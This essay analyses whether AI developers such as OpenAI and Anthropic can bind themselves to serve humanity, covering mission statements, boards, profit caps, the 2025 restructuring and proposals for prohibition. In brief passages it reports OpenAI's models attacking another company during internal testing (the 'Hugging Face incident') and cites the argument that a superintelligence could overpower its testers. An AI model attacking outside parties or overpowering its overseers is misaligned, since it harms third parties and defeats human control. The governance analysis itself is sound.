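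The history of bridge building offers some support for gradual deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas the failure rate is now below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers kept building bridges while the theory was still incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a collapsing bridge doesn't kill every engineer. The comparison also depends on each bridge being much like the last, whereas a superintelligence might differ from its predecessors in the most important respect, its ability to overpower the people testing it.

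Supporters of gradual deployment can cite the Hugging Face incident as a warning that came early enough for OpenAI to improve its monitoring. Critics can point out that OpenAI had warnings for two months and continued. The critics have the better argument about what happened, because learning from experience protects people only if a company stops when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused some training only after its models had attacked another company.

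Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no current method, including any from the guaranteed safe AI programme, can guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. Their further claim, that it would almost certainly kill everyone, needs more than the lack of a guarantee. It depends on their view of which goals training produces, and the evidence on that is much less clear. But a developer doesn't need to accept this claim to have a good reason to wait, because even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is far higher than the risk of collapse that any regulator accepts for a bridge.

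## Whether a developer can bind itself to serve humanity

Even if a developer could prove that its system never does anything its owner forbids, most people might gain nothing from it. Somebody still has to decide what the system is for, who may use it and who gets the money. Regulators, insurers and rival manufacturers limit those choices for a product such as a hospital pump. A company that owned the first superintelligence might face much weaker limits, so several developers have promised in advance to use superintelligence for everyone's good.

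A developer's promise to serve humanity is worth little if the company can break it unnoticed or cancel it once keeping it becomes expensive. The promise binds the company only if someone outside can see a breach and has the power to act on it.

### Mission statements and nonprofit boards

The simplest promise is a mission statement. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise, in very similar words, to benefit humanity, although their legal structures differ. A mission can guide people who already want to follow it, but it is usually too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and the company can often rewrite it.

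OpenAI has rewritten its mission statement several times. As a nonprofit, it must describe its mission in a yearly tax return, which the tax authorities can use to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the part about openness in 2018 and added the word "safely" in 2022. In the return for 2024 it cut the statement down to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The loss of "safely" doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about safety. But outsiders could have checked whether the company shared its plans or needed to make money, and the new sentence contains nothing as definite for them to check.

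A developer can give a nonprofit board the power to act on its mission. When OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board stayed in control of it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors could legally dismiss him, but they couldn't make his staff stay or make Microsoft keep supplying money and computers.

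*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), concludes that commercial interests prevailed over the mission. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, more cautiously suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. The caution seems right, because people still dispute why the board acted, and an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The directors may not have been defending the mission, but they would probably have lost in the same way if they had been.

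### Caps on profit

OpenAI also limited what its investors could earn. According to Murray and Andhov, investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company in history, and would have had no effect if OpenAI were only ordinarily successful.

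OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company instead, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps, so nobody outside can say exactly what the nonprofit gave up. But if the caps for all investors had come to $300 billion, the two arrangements would compare roughly like this:

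| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $520 billion |

The table omits a small stake that the nonprofit already held and a warrant it received in the restructuring. On these numbers, the nonprofit does better from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than about $405 billion. The exchange has also given it money sooner, and it is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But the nonprofit does much worse if OpenAI pays out trillions, so the public has lost most in the case the cap was meant for.

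The warrant will give the Foundation extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take the company's total value from about $500 billion to about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might be better off with caution. The Foundation's ordinary stake has a similar effect. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose nearly $17 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases.

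O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a different kind of limit in *The Windfall Clause*. Before anyone knew which company would succeed, a company would sign a contract to give away a rising share of any profits that were enormous compared with the world economy. The table applies their illustrative rates to a company that makes $2 trillion in a year when world output is $100 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Payment |
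|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% (the first $100 billion) | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% (the next $900 billion) | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% (here, the remaining $1 trillion) | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$209 billion** |

That is about $26 for each of eight billion people. Signing would cost very little today. Anthropic, for example, would owe nothing, because it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to its share filing, which Lévesque cites. The low cost is the clause's main attraction, because companies may accept a distant and unlikely expense that they would fight if it were due next year. But it also makes signing weak evidence of generosity. A company that signed might later move its profits to a firm that had not, and a company that earned a tenth of world output might be powerful enough to ignore a court. The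 clause also covers only the distribution of money, so a company could pay in full and still control a superintelligence by itself.

### The bargain of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It needed the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object, because they supervise charities in those states. Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by a state of about a million people, legally represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

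The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, compares the result with what came before.

| | Until 2025 | First proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's powers | Control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Approves safety decisions; appoints and can remove directors |
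| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |

The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, even if the company has harmed people who own no shares. Those who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

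The most important concession, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security matters, not the shareholders' financial interests. If a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, for example, the directors cannot release it merely because a delay would disappoint investors.

OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. The duty also seems to leave out prices and access, so of the four aims people have in mind when they call AI beneficial, it supports avoiding catastrophe much better than sharing the gains. The duty to consider only the mission is also less strict than it sounds, because a director who sincerely believes that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays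 ahead of its rivals can count an early release as serving the mission.

The Foundation keeps its power through "Class N" shares, which carry the right to appoint directors. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would control the board even if it sold its whole 26 per cent stake. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own rights. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the agreement at any time if both consent in writing, so whether it lasts depends largely on who is attorney general in ten or twenty years.

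Even a board with strong powers may not want to use them. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors, most of the voters would be deciding on their own removal. The agreement required the Foundation to have a second director who sat only on its board by October 2026. It met that requirement in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but the nine directors who sit on both boards can still outvote the other two.

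The scorecard also lists personal conflicts of interest. Altman owns stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that he holds no direct shares in OpenAI and now regards this as a mistake. He therefore has little to gain directly from OpenAI's share price, but its purchasing decisions may well benefit him through his stakes in the other companies.

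### What the safety committee has done

The Foundation's main instrument is its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or stop a release even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

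This is the best public evidence that any of OpenAI's governance promises has changed what the company did. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Kolter's evidence, as Not For Private Gain summarises it, omits when and why the committee used its powers. A request to delay an unfinished model by a week would count the same as a request for a six-month delay that let a rival take the lead.

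The Hugging Face incident was a harder test of the committee, because a veto over releases doesn't help while a model is still in internal testing. But the committee also has authority to oversee how OpenAI develops its models. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work.

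Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's legal role. If he was, he regards safety as mainly the company's job, even though he chairs the nonprofit board that is supposed to check the company.

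OpenAI also agreed to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. By September it had not published one. The OpenAI Foundation lists no such report among its news, but its latest item dates from 21 September. The duty also falls on the company, which could publish the report elsewhere. The agreement gives no exact date, but the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. Even a few weeks' delay matters, because the public has few other ways to learn how often the committee has intervened.

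### Whether OpenAI would still stop for a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that a race to AGI would leave too little time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but typically expected to step aside once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

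The promise fits the mission unusually well, because OpenAI doesn't have to build AGI itself to ensure that it benefits humanity. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. It could conclude that every rival has the wrong values, or that none has better than a 49 per cent chance of success. The ambiguity of "AGI" could also release OpenAI from the promise without OpenAI breaking it. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can now build it first, so the promise has lapsed.

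In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they don't mention stepping aside for anyone. The closest Altman (2026) comes in *Our principles* is to say that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. A company could do that while still competing. Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but he doesn't explain why the commitment to step aside is missing.

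The promise nevertheless remains in OpenAI's Charter, which the company has not withdrawn and which was still on its website in September. Delaware obtained a commitment that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and California's agreement describes the Charter the same way. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the commitment "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

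An attorney general might still argue that ignoring the promise breaches the agreement. A court would then have to decide whether a company that agrees to use a set of principles has agreed to keep every promise among them. That argument is reasonable but untested. OpenAI seems to have stopped planning around the promise. In its June policy agenda, it says that the five new principles guide its work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, which gives it a reason not to stop competing.

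### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, asked a federal court to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the company returned to nonprofit status and about $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to an OpenAI nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had sued only after failing to get majority control of its business. Altman testified that Musk had at first demanded 90 per cent of the business.

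Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*, reports that nine advisory jurors took about two hours to agree that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. OpenAI won because Musk had missed the legal deadline, and the court did not decide whether it had been faithful to its mission.

Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. Few people have both the legal standing and the money to bring such a case, and those who do may have their own motives. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general. In November California sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face incident, but the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on laws against unfair business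 practices and public nuisance. A court could decide that case, too, without ruling on whether OpenAI serves humanity.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic describes the resulting duty as balancing shareholders' financial interests with the public's benefit. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

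Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). This avoids one of OpenAI's weaknesses, since the trustees don't judge their own work as company directors or lose money if a model is late. But independence doesn't ensure that trustees know what humanity's interest requires. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls the trust a promising early step, but adds that experts disagree about whether speed or caution serves the public better.

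The trust can also fail in a more ordinary way, because its rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change it. The majority required grows as the trust gains power. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company has five classes of common stock and is selling only one to the public. If changing the trust took two-thirds of the votes, and the founders held the same share of them, they could block any change, or make one with about 17 per cent from others. The arrangement protects the mission from impatient investors, but gives much power to people whose own fortunes are in the company.

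Anthropic's trustees have not faced a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. If they appointed directors who then dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic has done better at reporting. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, ends with a commentary by the trustees. The report gives outsiders something to check, but it is not an independent verdict, because the company chose the goals and wrote the assessment.

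Anthropic's best-known promise, made in a 2023 company policy, was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic could change the policy because it had written it, and neither the charter nor the trust prevented the change.

In November the signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Anthropic had defended that decision at the time by arguing that if one careful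 developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

### Why competition weakens promises

Anthropic's defence is plausible, but it is also a good reason not to rely on a company's promises. If a developer may drop a commitment because its rivals are moving ahead, the commitment holds only when competition is weak, which is when people need it least.

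In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Desmarais recounts that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Lévesque argues that all the leading companies ultimately put money first in such disputes, but Anthropic's refusal is evidence against so general a claim, because it risked losing a large customer. Anthropic may have recovered some of the cost, since some people boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude. But the military still had a supplier in OpenAI, so the refusal mainly changed which company did the work.

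Whether a developer can keep a promise under competition depends on what the competing developers want. Two developers might both prefer a joint pause to any other outcome and fear only pausing alone. Each would then pause if it could be sure that the other had, so a conditional agreement with inspections could work. But if each would prefer to race ahead while the other paused, both would have a reason to cheat, and they would need someone else to enforce the agreement. Anthropic's argument suggests the first situation, but a company in the second would also have good reason to make that argument.

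Developers who worry about safety usually say that they must stay at the frontier. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society. A company that builds the best models can study their dangers first, and governments are more likely to listen to it.

Each new competitor makes the others hurry, so a careful company can increase the risk of catastrophe by joining the race. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if a careless company leads and 6 per cent if a careful one does. A careful company that joins with an even chance of leading lowers the average risk to 8 per cent, before counting the effect of the added rush. If the rush adds one percentage point, the total is 9 per cent and joining still reduces the risk, but if it adds three points, the total rises to 11 per cent, higher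 than if the company had stayed out.

Nobody knows how much developers founded out of concern for safety speed up AI development, but history gives some reason to suspect that the effect is large. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each group had a reasonable case for joining, but together they have added competitors. They have also done valuable safety research, some of which needed access to the most capable models. Staying at the frontier may therefore be right for a particular company, but that company is badly placed to judge, because the argument for staying also lets it keep its staff, investors and income.

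Going public will add to the pressure on OpenAI. Altman says that a nonprofit will still be in charge after the company lists its shares, and that the mission will take priority over shareholders' interests if they conflict. Asked what would happen if the share price fell, he replied, "Then it falls." He may mean it, but he is describing his own intentions, and future directors and executives will face the same choice with far more shareholders watching.

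### Leaving the decision to the public

The companies increasingly ask for outside rules. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. A common rule would solve part of the competition problem, because a developer that obeyed it would not fall behind others bound by it. But the rule would have to apply in every country able to build such systems, and the companies would still have a strong interest in its content.

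The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would take the decision to build superintelligence away from developers. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Safety and controllability are matters of fact that most voters can't judge, while public support depends on what kind of future people want, which scientists have no special right to decide.

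Both conditions need more detail before a government could apply them. If 80 per cent of researchers thought a design was safe and 20 per cent thought it would kill everyone, few people would call that a consensus, but waiting for unanimity would let a handful of sceptics block the technology indefinitely. Public support in one country is not humanity's consent, since everyone else would share the danger. A citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore proposes could help with the second condition, but it would have to include people from countries that have no AI companies of their own.

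A prohibition would also need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone built one. Most definitions compare a finished system with people, so they can be applied only after the system exists. A government could instead limit a proxy, such as the computing power used in a training run, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to train equally capable systems with less.

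Supporters of continued development object that a ban would delay cures and other benefits, and that a country that ignored it could gain a decisive advantage. Both objections are serious. But the risk of a country ignoring the ban is as much a reason for strong international enforcement as for continuing to build, and the people who would lose from a delay are among those who would be consulted under the Statement. OpenAI now says it wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could abandon such a limit whenever it chose, whereas the Statement would require it to get other people's permission before it started.
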